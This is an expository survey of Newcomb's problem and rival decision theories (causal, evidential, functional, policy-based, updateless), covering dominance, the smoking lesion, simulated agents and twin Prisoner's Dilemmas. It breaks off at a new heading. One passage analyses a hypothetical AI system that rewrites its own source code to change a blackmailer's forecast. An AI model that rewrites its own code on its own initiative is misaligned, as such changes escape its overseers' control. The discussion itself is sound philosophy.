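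### Forecasts and repeated dealings

Many of the examples that make Newcomblike problems look common involve people who meet again or who hear about one another. The causal rule already handles these, since a choice now can affect how the other person acts later. Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma, and after each round there is a probability d that they will play another. The agent's partner cooperates until she defects and then defects for good. Her expected totals are:

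- Always cooperate: 2/(1 − d)
- Always defect: 3 + d/(1 − d)

Cooperating does better than defecting when d is above 50%. At 80%, for instance, cooperating is worth 10 and defecting is worth 7. The partner needs no skill at prediction, because he only has to remember what she did.

*Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* uses this difference to explain why both answers to Newcomb's problem seem attractive. An agent should take both boxes if she plays once, but only one if the game repeats indefinitely. Someone whose instincts come from repeated games may apply them to a game she will play only once. Soares grants that people may have developed their concern for reputation and honor through repeated dealings in small tribes. Soares also grants that one can argue the causal rule handles such dealings, but somewhat disagrees.

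Soares also describes two acquaintances who are unreliable, can't keep a job and blame bad luck. He sees a hint of Newcomb's problem here, since neither can act unreliably while seeming reliable. But an employer who dismisses one of them after a month of missed shifts is responding to the missed shifts. Turning up is already the right choice for her under causal decision theory, provided she values the job enough. Only an employer who turns her away on sight, before she has missed a shift, is acting on a prediction.

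## The case that the causal rule does not fail

Defenders of the causal rule can accept every average in the previous section. But they deny that one-boxers' higher winnings make taking one box the better choice, because most one-boxers had more money in front of them when they chose than most two-boxers did.

### The argument for taking both boxes

The dominance argument runs as follows:

1. When the agent chooses, the closed box already holds either $1,000,000 or nothing.
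2. Nothing she does now can change which.
3. If it holds the million, taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000 and taking one gets her $1,000,000.
4. If it is empty, taking both gets her $1,000 and taking one gets her nothing.
5. If one option is better in every state, and her choice has no influence over which state holds, she should take that option.
6. So she should take both boxes.

Premises 1, 3 and 4 only describe the problem, so a critic has to reject 2 or 5.

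Someone might reject premise 2 because they suspect that the choice affects the earlier forecast. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* gives some evidence that many people do. In 1974, 483 of the 652 *Scientific American* readers who wrote in about the problem (74%) favored one box, as did 17 of the 19 participants in a 1979 experiment. Most participants took one box in one of the paper's two new studies, but most took both boxes in the other, which did more to rule out backward causation. So some people who take one box may not disagree with the causal rule.

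James Joyce's version of the problem, quoted in *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018), makes premise 2 hard to doubt. On Friday, a psychologist deposits $1,000,000 in the agent's bank account if he expects her to refuse a thousand-dollar bill, and nothing if he expects her to accept it. On Monday, he stops her on her way to the bank and offers her the bill. Refusing it then obviously won't put money in the account.

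Evidential decision theorists reject premise 5 because they think it matters that the choice is evidence about the state. The example of the friend behind the closed box is meant to answer them. Whatever she saw in the box, she would advise the agent to take both boxes. As Neal presents the argument, the agent already knows what this better-informed friend would say, so the agent should follow the advice even if the friend is imaginary.

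Ahmed replies that the agent faces different problems before and after she learns what is in the box. Her act is a sign of the contents only before she learns them, so different acts can be rational at the two times.

A story by the philosopher John Pollock illustrates a drawback of this reply. The predictor bases its prediction on a gene with two variants, and the agent can take a test that tells her which variant she has, and therefore what is in the box. Suppose that the variants are equally common, the predictor is 80% accurate, and taking the test is no sign of which variant she has. Under the evidential rule, taking one box without the test is worth $800,000. If she takes the test, she will take both boxes whatever it shows, which is worth 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000. So under this rule she should refuse the test even if it is free, and pay up to $299,000 to avoid it.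 Under the causal rule, the test neither helps nor harms her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2024 proof by Nielsen that only causal decision theory respects the value of information.

The causal rule has embarrassments of its own, though. The buyer in the adversarial offer pays 20 cents to avoid an offer he could simply decline. Ahmed's *Newcomb insurance* problem goes further and turns the dominance argument against the causal rule. The closed box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise nothing. The open box is empty. After she has chosen, but before she looks inside, she must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Her totals are:

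| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

If the predictor is more than 75% accurate, both rules tell her to bet "right" when the time comes. But whatever the forecast was, taking both boxes and betting "wrong" pays $50 more than taking one and betting "right", and taking one and betting "wrong" pays $50 more than taking both and betting "right". So whichever she took, a friend behind the box could tell her that she had missed $50. Ahmed concludes that "you could have done better" is no argument for the causal rule, since people who follow it are open to the same complaint.

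Neal answers that nobody could set up this problem using ordinary statistics. An agent who applies the causal rule to whole plans will want to bet "wrong" and will then waver over how many boxes to take, as the agent in Death in Damascus wavers between cities. Her final choice is effectively random, so only a detailed simulation of her thoughts could forecast it. But Neal acknowledges that an agent who treats her later bet as given seems to reach a stable choice. Neal's answer therefore depends on enough participants choosing whole plans.

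### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In *Newcomb University*, a satirical dialogue, a visitor tours a campus where children, animals and freshmen never get electric shocks. Only the experts in avoiding shocks put their fingers in the outlets and get shocked.

David Lewis answered in 1981 that two-boxers never had the chance to become millionaires. By the time they chose, their closed boxes were empty, because the predictor had reserved the million for people who would choose irrationally. Two-boxers took all the money there was. One-boxers mostly chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and picked the smaller sum.

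Neal's example of a predictor who goes by categories shows how this can happen. The predictor, as before, forecasts "one box" for everyone in the small category and for 14% of the large one. The average winnings are then:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Small category (20% of people) | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Large category (80% of people) | $140,000 | $141,000 |
| Everyone | about $771,000 | about $232,000 |

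Two-boxers are $1,000 richer than one-boxers in each category but far poorer overall, because 73% of one-boxers belong to the lucky category and only 11% of two-boxers do. A two-boxer who switched to one box would lose $1,000 and stay in the same category, so Lewis's reply seems plainly right here.

Critics object to the claim that the predictor rewards irrationality. Suppose an eccentric gave a million dollars to everyone who rejected causal decision theory, whatever they went on to choose. Causal decision theorists would miss out through no fault in their theory. Critics call a problem *fair* when the payoffs depend only on what an agent chooses, or would choose, not on how she reaches that choice. The eccentric's prize is unfair in this sense, as is the program that cooperates only with entries that provably follow the causal rule. But an accurate predictor in Newcomb's problem pays anyone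 who is going to take one box, whether out of superstition, laziness or evidential decision theory. On this view, a two-boxer can't complain of discrimination, because she would have got the million if she had been going to choose differently.

Whether Newcomb's problem is fair depends on how the predictor works. In the example with categories, 45% of the people in the small category take both boxes and still get the million, so the prize depends on the category, not the choice. The critics' point is much stronger when the predictor examines the agent's own reasoning, because a change in that reasoning would have changed the forecast.

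Even then, a defender can say that "would choose" can mean either the act the agent is about to perform or the tendency the predictor detected earlier. The million depends on the tendency. A test that is fair to tendencies may show which tendency earns more without showing what to do once the boxes are filled.

### Rational acts and profitable dispositions

Defenders of causal decision theory distinguish whether an act is rational from whether it is beneficial to be disposed to do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist can hold that a rational person would prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box. On this view, taking one box would still be irrational, even though it resulted from rational preparation.

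A person who hasn't prepared should take both boxes. The encyclopedia calls this choice *conditionally* rational, meaning that it is rational given her actual circumstances, even if her own past mistakes led to them.

Joyce describes the same division in an imagined conversation between a causal decision theorist and a one-boxer, which *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* discusses. The causal decision theorist admits that she would have been better off as the one-boxing type, but says this gives her no reason to take one box now. Joyce calls an act's value as news its *auspiciousness* and its value as a means its *efficacy*. A two-boxer may wish she were going to take one box, because that would be good news about her bank balance. People feel torn because auspiciousness favors taking one box and efficacy favors taking two, but only efficacy should guide the choice.

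If this distinction explained why people take both boxes, two-boxers who had forgotten their choice would prefer to learn that they had taken only one. The paper found that non-philosophers who took both boxes did not make this distinction. Joyce could still be right about how two-boxers *should* think, but the finding suggests that many take both boxes for a different reason.

Some critics think the defence must fail if the prediction is certain to be correct, because the agent is then just choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000. The encyclopedia gives Howard Sobel's reply that certainty changes nothing. A one-boxer is sure to get the million, but she would still have had $1,000 more if she had taken both boxes.

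### Theories that put success first

Greene argues that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about what a thought experiment should vary, and he doubts that their quarrel is about expected utility at all. He compares decision theorists to researchers who test drugs. An experiment changes one thing, the independent variable, and measures what happens to another. Decision theorists run their experiments only in thought, and they measure how well people do.

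In Joyce's version, with the deposit in the bank, everyone who accepts the $1,000 ends up $1,000 richer than if they had refused, if we vary the act and hold the forecast fixed. If we instead compare people who accept with people who refuse and let the forecast vary, those who refuse are richer, but this difference is a correlation, not an effect of refusing. If we assigned people different decision theories before the psychologist studied them, those whose theory recommends refusing would tend to get the million, and their theory would be a cause of it.

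Greene applies the same tests to a *transparent* version, in which the psychologist tells the agent whether the money is in her account before she decides. The three experiments favor these choices:

| What the experiment varies | Deposit unknown | Deposit known |
|---|---|---|
| The act, with the forecast held fixed | Accept | Accept |
| The act, with any unknown forecast free to vary | Refuse | Accept |
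| The decision theory | Refuse | Refuse |

The rows match the causal rule, the evidential rule and what Greene calls a *success-first* theory. People who follow either the causal or the evidential rule end up poor in the transparent version. Evidential decision theorists therefore can't rely on "why ain'cha rich?", because a success-first theorist can ask them the same question.

The philosopher David Gauthier proposed a standard of this kind in 1986. Under his standard, a disposition to choose is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect to make choices at least as good as those any other disposition would lead to. Greene finds support in the economist Thomas Schelling's work. Suppose two people in separate rooms each name "heads" or "tails" and win a prize if they match. Under standard game theory, neither has a reason to prefer one answer, so both should pick at random, which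 would win half the time. In practice, a large majority say "heads" and win much more often. Schelling concluded that the best rule for such a game is a rational rule, whatever its justification.

The Schelling example supports only part of the case. Someone who says "heads" is making the best choice available to her, given what she expects the other person to say, so the causal rule endorses it. In the transparent version, by contrast, a person who refuses the $1,000 can see that she gets nothing in return. Greene's third experiment does show which theory is better to have when the psychologist visits, but a defender of the causal rule already grants that. The defender is asking what to do on Monday, when a person can change only her act.

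### From the smoking lesion to Newcomb's problem

In August 2026, Neal tried to settle the matter by starting from a case where nearly everyone accepts the causal answer and changing the case a little at a time. Anyone who ends up taking one box should be able to say which change made the causal answer wrong.

The case starts with the smoking lesion. If a healthy non-smoker asks a dying smoker, "If you're so smart, why are ya dying?", the smoker can answer that she has the lesion through no fault of her own, and that the non-smoker gave up a pleasure for nothing. Neal suspects that people favor smoking because they think about causes, and that the tickle defence is an attempt to explain this verdict afterwards without mentioning causes.

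The next case removes the tickle by having the lesion affect people's *decision rule*. Everyone has the same beliefs, and everyone wants to smoke, though less than they want to avoid cancer. Researchers have assigned people at random to smoke or abstain and found no difference in cancer rates. Yet among people who choose for themselves, smokers get more cancer. The lesion must therefore make people more likely to follow a rule, such as the causal one, that leads them to smoke. The agent has no craving that sets her apart, so her choice is her only evidence about whether she has the lesion.

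Supporters of the evidential rule have to disagree with Neal at this point or accept that they should not smoke. Ahmed and Eells deny that the case is possible. Ahmed points out that a real lesion would also cause smoking in people who had never heard of the correlation, which their decision rule couldn't explain. Neal replies that we can suppose everyone has heard of it. Eells argues that rational people all use the correct rule, so a lesion can't make them use different ones. Neal answers that intelligent people have disagreed about the correct rule for decades, so many of them must be making a mistake.

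Neal argues for smoking with a comparison. Suppose you noticed that people who seem to you to decide rationally get cancer more often than people who seem to decide badly. You wouldn't try to avoid cancer by making decisions you considered bad. This is persuasive if you are already confident about which decisions are bad. But a supporter of the evidential rule thinks abstaining is the *good* decision in this case, so the comparison may not persuade her.

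In the third case, an *impersonal* Newcomb problem, money replaces cancer and the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. The closed box holds $1,000,000 for every participant if most of the population would take one box, and otherwise nothing for anyone. Participants know that the proportion of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, and they consider the two equally likely. If the agent sees herself as typical, taking one box should raise her probability that one-boxers are the majority to

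(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Under the evidential rule, taking one box is then worth $800,000 and taking both is worth $201,000, so she should take one. Yet all the closed boxes have the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with exactly $1,000 more than one-boxers, and nobody in the population can argue against two-boxing by pointing to richer one-boxers.

A critic could compare several populations instead. If half of all towns had 80% one-boxers and half had 20%, one-boxers across all the towns would average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. But one-boxers would do better because more of them live in generous towns, and taking one box doesn't change where a person lives. Someone who counts logical dependence as well as causation might have a better objection if she thinks that most of the population reasons as she does, since she could then infer something from her own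 conclusion about how many people reach it. But it seems doubtful that most people in a whole city of strangers reason as she does.

Neal's last case is Newcomb's problem, with separate forecasts for different categories of people. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and much else. The predictor is 80% accurate, perhaps by using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. The agent doesn't know which facts the predictor uses or how they relate to her choice. Neal argues that if she knew all the causal links, she would see that she should take both boxes, just as she should smoke if she knew about the lesion. Since this holds however the links run, she should also take both boxes when she doesn't know how they run.

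This final argument is the dominance argument again, applied to causal links instead of the contents of the box, and Ahmed would reject it for the same reason as before. Neal's explanation of why people resist it is more original. With a lesion there are only two possibilities, and both are easy to picture. In a realistic Newcomb problem there are countless possible links, so people overlook that taking both boxes is better under each one. Neal suggests that they then fall back on what Shafir and Tversky called "quasi-magical" thinking, in which people act as if their choice could influence something they know it can't.

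The steps are a serious objection to the evidential rule, but a weaker one to critics such as Yudkowsky and Soares, who already have reason to take both boxes when the predictor relies on something like brain volume. These critics disagree with the causal rule when the predictor runs or studies the agent's reasoning itself, and none of the four cases includes such a predictor.

### A predictor who simulates the agent

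Neal treats that kind of predictor separately. He argues that nobody could predict human choices with near-perfect accuracy without simulating a person's thoughts in detail, since a stray memory or a broken pencil might change someone's mind. He also assumes that such a simulation would be conscious. An agent then can't tell whether she is the real participant or the simulation, so she can't be sure of premises 1 and 2 of the dominance argument. If she is the simulation, nobody has filled the box yet, and her choice will determine what goes into it.

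Suppose she gives each possibility a probability of one half and wants the real participant to be rich. Taking one box instead of two causes a loss of $1,000 if she is real and a gain of $1,000,000 if she is simulated. Its advantage under the causal rule is

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

so she should take one box. Neal concludes that the causal rule gives the right answer in every version of Newcomb's problem. People who feel sure that one box is right are, on this account, imagining an almost perfect predictor, and the causal rule agrees with them about that case.

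The conclusion depends on what the simulated agent wants. If she cared only about her own fate, she would gain nothing by taking one box, so she should choose as if she were real and take both. Neal thinks such indifference to the real person would be bizarre in someone who can't tell whether she is real or simulated. The argument also requires the predictor to create a conscious being. A predictor who proved what a program would do by reading its code might never run it, so the program would have no reason to wonder whether it was inside a simulation. Neal excludes artificial participants because he takes the standard problem to be about people.

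### How many philosophers take both boxes

In the latest large survey of philosophers' views, reported in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers put 100 questions to 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show that 1,071 of them answered the question about Newcomb's problem, while the other 714 skipped it or didn't know the problem well enough. Among those who answered, two-boxers led one-boxers by 39% to 31%, and another 31% gave some other answer, such as being undecided.

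Specialists favor taking both boxes by a much wider margin. The forum post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 73% of the 48 decision theorists chose both boxes and 21% chose one. One-boxers led in only two of the fields it lists, aesthetics and ancient Greek and Roman philosophy, each with fewer than 20 respondents.

The post's writer, who favors one box, thinks the decision theorists are "astonishingly wrong". Decision theorists may favor two boxes because they know the arguments well, but people who find causal decision theory convincing may also be more likely to specialize in the subject. The survey can't separate these two explanations.

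## Ways to bring the dependence into the calculation

Someone who thinks an agent should take one box, or cooperate with her copy, has to explain what the agent should calculate instead. One option is to keep the causal rule and have her act before the predictor does. Others change what she believes about her situation, what she imagines changing when she compares her options, or which links between her choice and the outcome she counts. Most of these proposals lead to taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but they give different answers in cases that involve copies, lesions, or a predictor whose action the agent can already see.

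### Binding oneself before the forecast

An agent who follows the causal rule would bind herself to take one box if she could do so before the predictor examined her.

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz accepts this but points out that a bound agent doesn't decide anything when she reaches the boxes, because she has turned her later self into an automaton that carries out the plan.

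Committing to a choice can't affect a forecast that someone has already made. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, mention a predictor who bases the forecast on the agent's DNA at birth. If she follows causal decision theory, she will plan to take both boxes at every later point in her life.

A blackmail case from Soares and Fallenstein shows how this limit can hurt an agent that can rewrite itself. A researcher has a copy of an AI system's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the system $150 each unless the system pays him $100, and he releases it only if reading the code convinces him that the system will pay. After he gets the code but before he decides, the system can rewrite itself so that it never pays.

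Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, calculates the expected cost of each option under causal decision theory. If the researcher releases the virus with probability p, rewriting itself costs the system $150p on average, and not rewriting costs $100p, because without the rewrite the system will pay. Under the causal rule, the system therefore does not rewrite itself. The researcher can work this out from the code, and so releases the virus.

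Schwarz doubts that an agent can in general avoid such trouble by binding herself early, before she hears of any particular predictor. His counterexample is *Newcomb's Revenge*, where the boxes look the same as before, but the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if he expected the agent to take *both* boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the revenge version, so people committed to one box in the original problem get $1,000, and people committed to two get $1,001,000. With perfect predictors, committing to one box gains $999,000 in the original problem and loses $1,000,000 in the revenge version, so it pays only if the agent expects to meet the original more often. A commenter on Schwarz's post thinks she should expect this, because people reward trustworthy characters all the time and hardly anyone punishes them.

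Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. Barnett gives a counterexample. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent, but she gets $100 off if she preregistered last year, and she can't remember whether she did. If p is the probability that she preregistered, joining now has an expected value of $100p − $50. She should therefore join only if p is at least 50%, even though preregistering and then joining would have been the best plan.

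But the gym discount depends on whether she filled in a form, and nobody at the gym forecasts what she will do. In Newcomb's problem, the money depends on a forecast of the choice she is now making. The shortcut is plausible only where the payoff is linked to the choice in this way, so it needs a theory that represents the link.

### Wondering whether one is the simulation

Neal argued that an agent who might be the predictor's simulation, and who cares about the real participant, should take one box under standard causal decision theory. Cooper and colleagues ask how far this idea extends.

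Suppose the predictor is right only 75% of the time. She might achieve this by tossing a coin. On heads, she fills the closed box at random. On tails, she simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box.

Philosophers disagree about what probability the agent should then assign to being the simulation. According to *halfing*, finding herself in front of the boxes gives her no evidence about the coin. She assigns tails a probability of 1/2 and splits it equally between being the simulation and being the real participant, so she is simulated with probability 1/4. According to *thirding*, she could be real after heads, real after tails, or simulated after tails, and she gives these three positions equal weight, so the probability is 1/3.

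With the usual amounts of money, both figures favor one box. But suppose the open box holds $400,000. An agent who planned ahead would choose one box, which is worth $750,000 against $650,000 for both. Under thirding, the causal rule agrees:

1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $400,000 ≈ $66,667

Under halfing, the same calculation gives 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $400,000 = −$50,000, and she takes both. The causal rule reproduces the best plan here only if she counts her possible positions correctly.

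Cooper and colleagues then turn to people who merely resemble the agent. Dorothea faces a Prisoner's Dilemma with her twin Theodora, who must choose twice and forgets the first choice before making the second. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would behave exactly this way if, for each choice, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, and with probability 5/6 did what the majority did, and otherwise did the opposite. Dorothea could then be any of six simulations or herself, so she gives a probability of only 1/7 to being Dorothea rather than a simulation.

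When the other party's behavior varies smoothly (differentiably) with the agent's own probabilities, Cooper and colleagues prove that she can always find beliefs of this kind under which the causal rule permits the best advance plan, though it may permit other plans too. The method assumes that she can randomize and that choices at different times are independent draws. If the dependence jumps, for example because a predictor treats a 99.9% chance of cooperation quite differently from certainty, then in some cases no reasonable beliefs about her position make the causal rule permit the best plan.

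This approach requires some very strange beliefs. The forum post *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* dismisses this style of reasoning because we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious and that the agent knows she is. A commenter answered that a simulation would predict the agent badly if it lacked something that she notices in herself and that affects her choices. This is a good reply where there is a simulation, but Theodora needn't simulate anybody. If she doesn't, the remaining 6/7 measures how closely her choices follow Dorothea's, and is hard to see as a belief about who Dorothea is.

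### Putting the decision in the graph

*Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) derives one-boxing from the causal rule without requiring the agent to doubt its own identity. Spohn had defended taking both boxes since 1976, but came to think that two-boxers sounded self-pitying when they complained that irrationality was being rewarded.

His argument is easiest to follow in the *toxin puzzle*, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist will pay an agent $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks her intention, and she keeps the money whether or not she drinks. At noon she will have no reason to drink, and since she can foresee this, she seems unable to form the intention.

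Spohn replies that she can decide tonight. He takes being decided to include refusing to reconsider. Her decision then causes both the scanner's reading and tomorrow's drinking, and $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness. So she decides to drink, and at noon she does so without reconsidering.

In Newcomb's problem, Spohn likewise draws arrows from the agent's decision to her act and to the forecast. If she intervenes on the decision, the act and the forecast both change, so taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both boxes is worth $11,000. Every arrow in this graph is ordinary causation. A graph that leaves out the decision has to show the link between act and forecast as an arrow running back in time, but Spohn thinks that arrow only reflects their common cause, the decision. He still advises people with a smoking gene to smoke, because their decision doesn't cause the gene.

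The account requires the decision to come before the forecast, but people usually first hear about the boxes after the predictor has filled them. Spohn suggests that a rational agent was committed to one box all along and discovers this by deliberating, much as people who have never thought about polar bears in Africa already have an opinion about them. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. The suggestion gives little help to someone who looks for such a commitment in herself and finds none.

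Barnett's *policy-based causal decision theory* replaces the early decision with the agent's *policy*, meaning the mapping from decision problems to acts that makes her the kind of agent she is. The value of an act a is

U(a) = Σ_o P(o | do(policy = π_a)) · u(o)

where o ranges over the outcomes and π_a is the policy of doing a in this problem. In Newcomb's problem the numbers are the same as Spohn's, and Barnett suspects that the theories are equivalent. The policy doesn't cause lesions or termites, so the agent smokes and refuses to pay the XOR blackmailer.

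It is hard to say what this policy is physically. In a deterministic universe, the initial state already fixes how everyone will choose, and nobody should deliberate as if she controlled that state. Barnett therefore identifies the policy with the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's procedure. For an AI system, this is its original source code. The researcher in the blackmail case has that code, so a policy of never paying changes his forecast, and he doesn't release the virus.

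MacDermott and colleagues place the policy later, in what the agent's own machine compiled from the source code. An agent who intervenes there takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor studies the policy, but she still defects against a twin in the prisoner's dilemma. She would cooperate if she intervened on the shared source code, so whether she cooperates with a copy depends on how far upstream she intervenes. Further upstream, she may reach a lesion that shaped her policy, and would then give up smoking. Barnett admits that the line between a policy and a lesion that influences it looks "worryingly arbitrary".

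### Treating the act as news

Evidential decision theory replaces the intervention with conditioning. The agent conditions on her act and counts every correlation between it and the outcome, without having to decide which correlations should count. She therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with an identical program in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The cost is that she also pays the XOR blackmailer and, unless the tickle defence succeeds, gives up smoking because of a lesion.

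Yudkowsky and Soares add that the theory makes an agent's choice depend on what she already expects to do. If she is certain that she will take $1, she can't condition on taking $100, so she takes the $1. Schwarz rejects this argument in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Many philosophers think we can make sense of probabilities conditional on events of probability zero, and even if the value of taking $100 were undefined, it wouldn't follow that taking $1 was better.

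One repair is to condition on a policy and ignore what the agent has observed. Suppose the agent in the blackmail letter case compares policies this way, and the probability of termites is p. If her policy is to pay, the letter comes only when the house is sound, so her expected loss is p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000. If her policy is to refuse, her expected loss is only p × $1,000,000, so she should refuse. MacDermott and colleagues think this *updateless* version of evidential decision theory is probably good enough for practical purposes, since it seems to differ from functional decision theory only in disputed cases such as the smoking lesion.

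### Choosing the output of the procedure

Functional decision theory restores the intervention but applies it to a mathematical fact. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, the agent chooses the act a with the highest value of

E[u | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

Here P stands for her probabilities, G for her graph and x for what she has observed. FDT(P, G, x) is the output of her decision procedure on these inputs, so her model of the world contains a node for the result of the calculation she is performing. This is harmless, because her model can contain the node before she knows the result.

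When two identical programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Draw a node for the procedure's output on the input that both programs receive.
2. Draw an arrow from it to each program's act, because both machines compute that output.
3. Set the node to "cooperate" and follow the arrows. Both programs cooperate, which is worth 2.
4. Set the node to "defect". Both programs defect, which is worth 1.
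5. Output "cooperate".

The payoffs of 3 and 0 never enter the calculation. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the output to the forecast, and the values are again $990,000 and $11,000. Even if the agent is nearly certain that she will take one box and that it is full, she doesn't take the extra $1,000, because when she imagines a different output, she also imagines a different forecast. In the smoking lesion problem, no arrow runs from the output to the lesion, so she smokes.

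Defenders of two-boxing will object that taking both boxes dominates taking one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that every way of imagining alternatives has its own version of dominance. Taking both is better in every state only if we hold the forecast fixed, and whether to hold it fixed is the point in dispute.

Functional decision theory also treats observations unusually. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor puts $1 million in the second box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing that box full. Under the theory, an agent who sees the million should still take only the second box, because a procedure that does so when it sees a full box earns $990,010 on average, while one that takes both earns $11,000. For the same reason, a hitchhiker should pay her driver once she has reached the city.

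MacDermott and colleagues sort the theories by the kind of link they count and by whether the agent conditions on what she has observed:

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Both | Both | Defect |
| Causal, updateless | One | One | Defect |
| Evidential | One | Both | Cooperate |
| Evidential, updateless | One | One | Cooperate |
| Functional, conditioning on observations | One | Both | Cooperate |
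| Functional | One | One | Cooperate |

A commenter on Schwarz's post describes a case with no predictor. Three identical autopilots fly a plane by majority vote, so that one fault does no harm. Each can work out that the other two will almost certainly agree, in which case its own vote changes nothing. Its vote matters only if the others have failed, and then the plane should land at the nearest airport. Under the causal rule, all three therefore vote to divert, and the plane never reaches its destination.

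Schwarz answers that a sensible designer would have each autopilot decide as if the others weren't there. But he then considers three human pilots who vote after reasoning from the same data. Intuitively they should vote to fly on, but the causal rule seems to imply that they should divert. He calls this "at first glance, perplexing", and notes that such a case would be fairly easy to set up.

### Supposing that the procedure had a different output

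To evaluate an option that her procedure doesn't choose, the agent has to reason about a counterpossible. As Schwarz explains, mathematicians who suppose something false in order to refute it accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If the agent reasons that way, she must conclude that, had her procedure recommended both boxes, the closed box would have been empty and would also have held a million dollars and a round square. The same flaw let LaVictoire's naive program prove spurious counterfactuals.

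Her probabilities may also be logically incoherent. She presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic while she supposes that her procedure had a different output, but basic arithmetic may entail that it didn't. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem of James Joyce's, which derives expected-utility reasoning from simpler principles, covers their theory. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

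It is also unclear how much else the supposition should change. A different output now might mean different outputs in the past, or in other decision problems. The commenter who discussed the autopilots suspects that one using functional decision theory would crash the plane, because its calculation would assume a different history of commands from the one the instruments show. Schwarz thinks it wouldn't, but nobody has specified the theory well enough to settle the matter.

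Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. They argue that mathematicians reason without trouble about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory, and that an agent needs to answer only a narrow range of questions about how predictors would respond to her. But mathematicians don't know whether such a conjecture is true, whereas an agent who follows Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is nearly certain that she will take one box, so when she considers taking both she has to suppose something she believes to be false.

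Their formula avoids the explosion of consequences in another way. The agent follows the arrows in a graph she is given, instead of deriving anything from the false supposition. The problem is then how to build the graph from observation, which Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge may be the theory's largest open problem. An experimenter can test an ordinary causal arrow by assigning acts at random, but MacDermott and colleagues point out that we can't say, even in principle, how an agent would find out where the logical arrows go.

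A commenter on the forum post replies that causal graphs have shaky foundations too, because Pearl's definitions of cause and intervention are somewhat circular. This is a fair point about the definitions, but people who disagree about a drug's effects can still test them in a trial.

The agent could ask what would happen if she used a *different* procedure. That supposition is at least possible, and both Schwarz and Barnett suggest something like it. Yudkowsky and Soares object that the predictor studied the procedure she actually uses. To make the forecast match her choice, she would have to imagine the predictor responding as if that procedure had behaved differently, which brings back the impossible supposition. Barnett's theory avoids this objection because, on it, she supposes that she had been a different kind of agent from the start, in which case the predictor would have examined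 that agent.

### When two processes run the same procedure

The post *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* asks a related question. If an agent's procedure had a different output, would her brother's procedure also have a different output? If Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, chose differently, would Claude Opus 4.7 also choose differently? A predictor almost never runs exactly the agent's algorithm, so the post concludes that functional decision theory gives no answer even in Newcomb's problem, unless the predictor uses an exact simulation.

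The post also describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. A commenter says it runs the same algorithm as ours, because knowing one output helps to work out the other. To show that this isn't mere correlation, the commenter imagines twins in a red room and a blue room, running on programming languages that are identical except that capital and small letters are swapped. Translating between the languages provably never changes what a program does, and swapping "red" and "blue" throughout a record of the calculation gives another valid calculation. So if one twin cooperates, the other does too.

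This deals well with differences in notation, but it doesn't settle the case of the brother, for whom no such proof exists. Another commenter objects to treating sameness as all or nothing. But if two brothers choose alike 70% of the time, the match could come from shared reasoning or from shared genes. Functional decision theory counts only shared reasoning, so it needs some way to work out how much of the 70% comes from each.

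Barnett instead uses physical history to decide whether two agents share a policy. Suppose two students each program an agent by copying the same algorithm from a whiteboard. The writing on the whiteboard is the policy of both agents, and they cooperate. Now suppose the whiteboard says only "design an agent employing your favourite decision theory", and the students happen to write identical programs. Each program has its own policy node, so changing one does not change the other, and the causal argument for defecting applies again. The criterion is clear, but it implies that an agent should defect in this case even if she knows the other program will choose as she does.

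### Refusing a one-dollar demand

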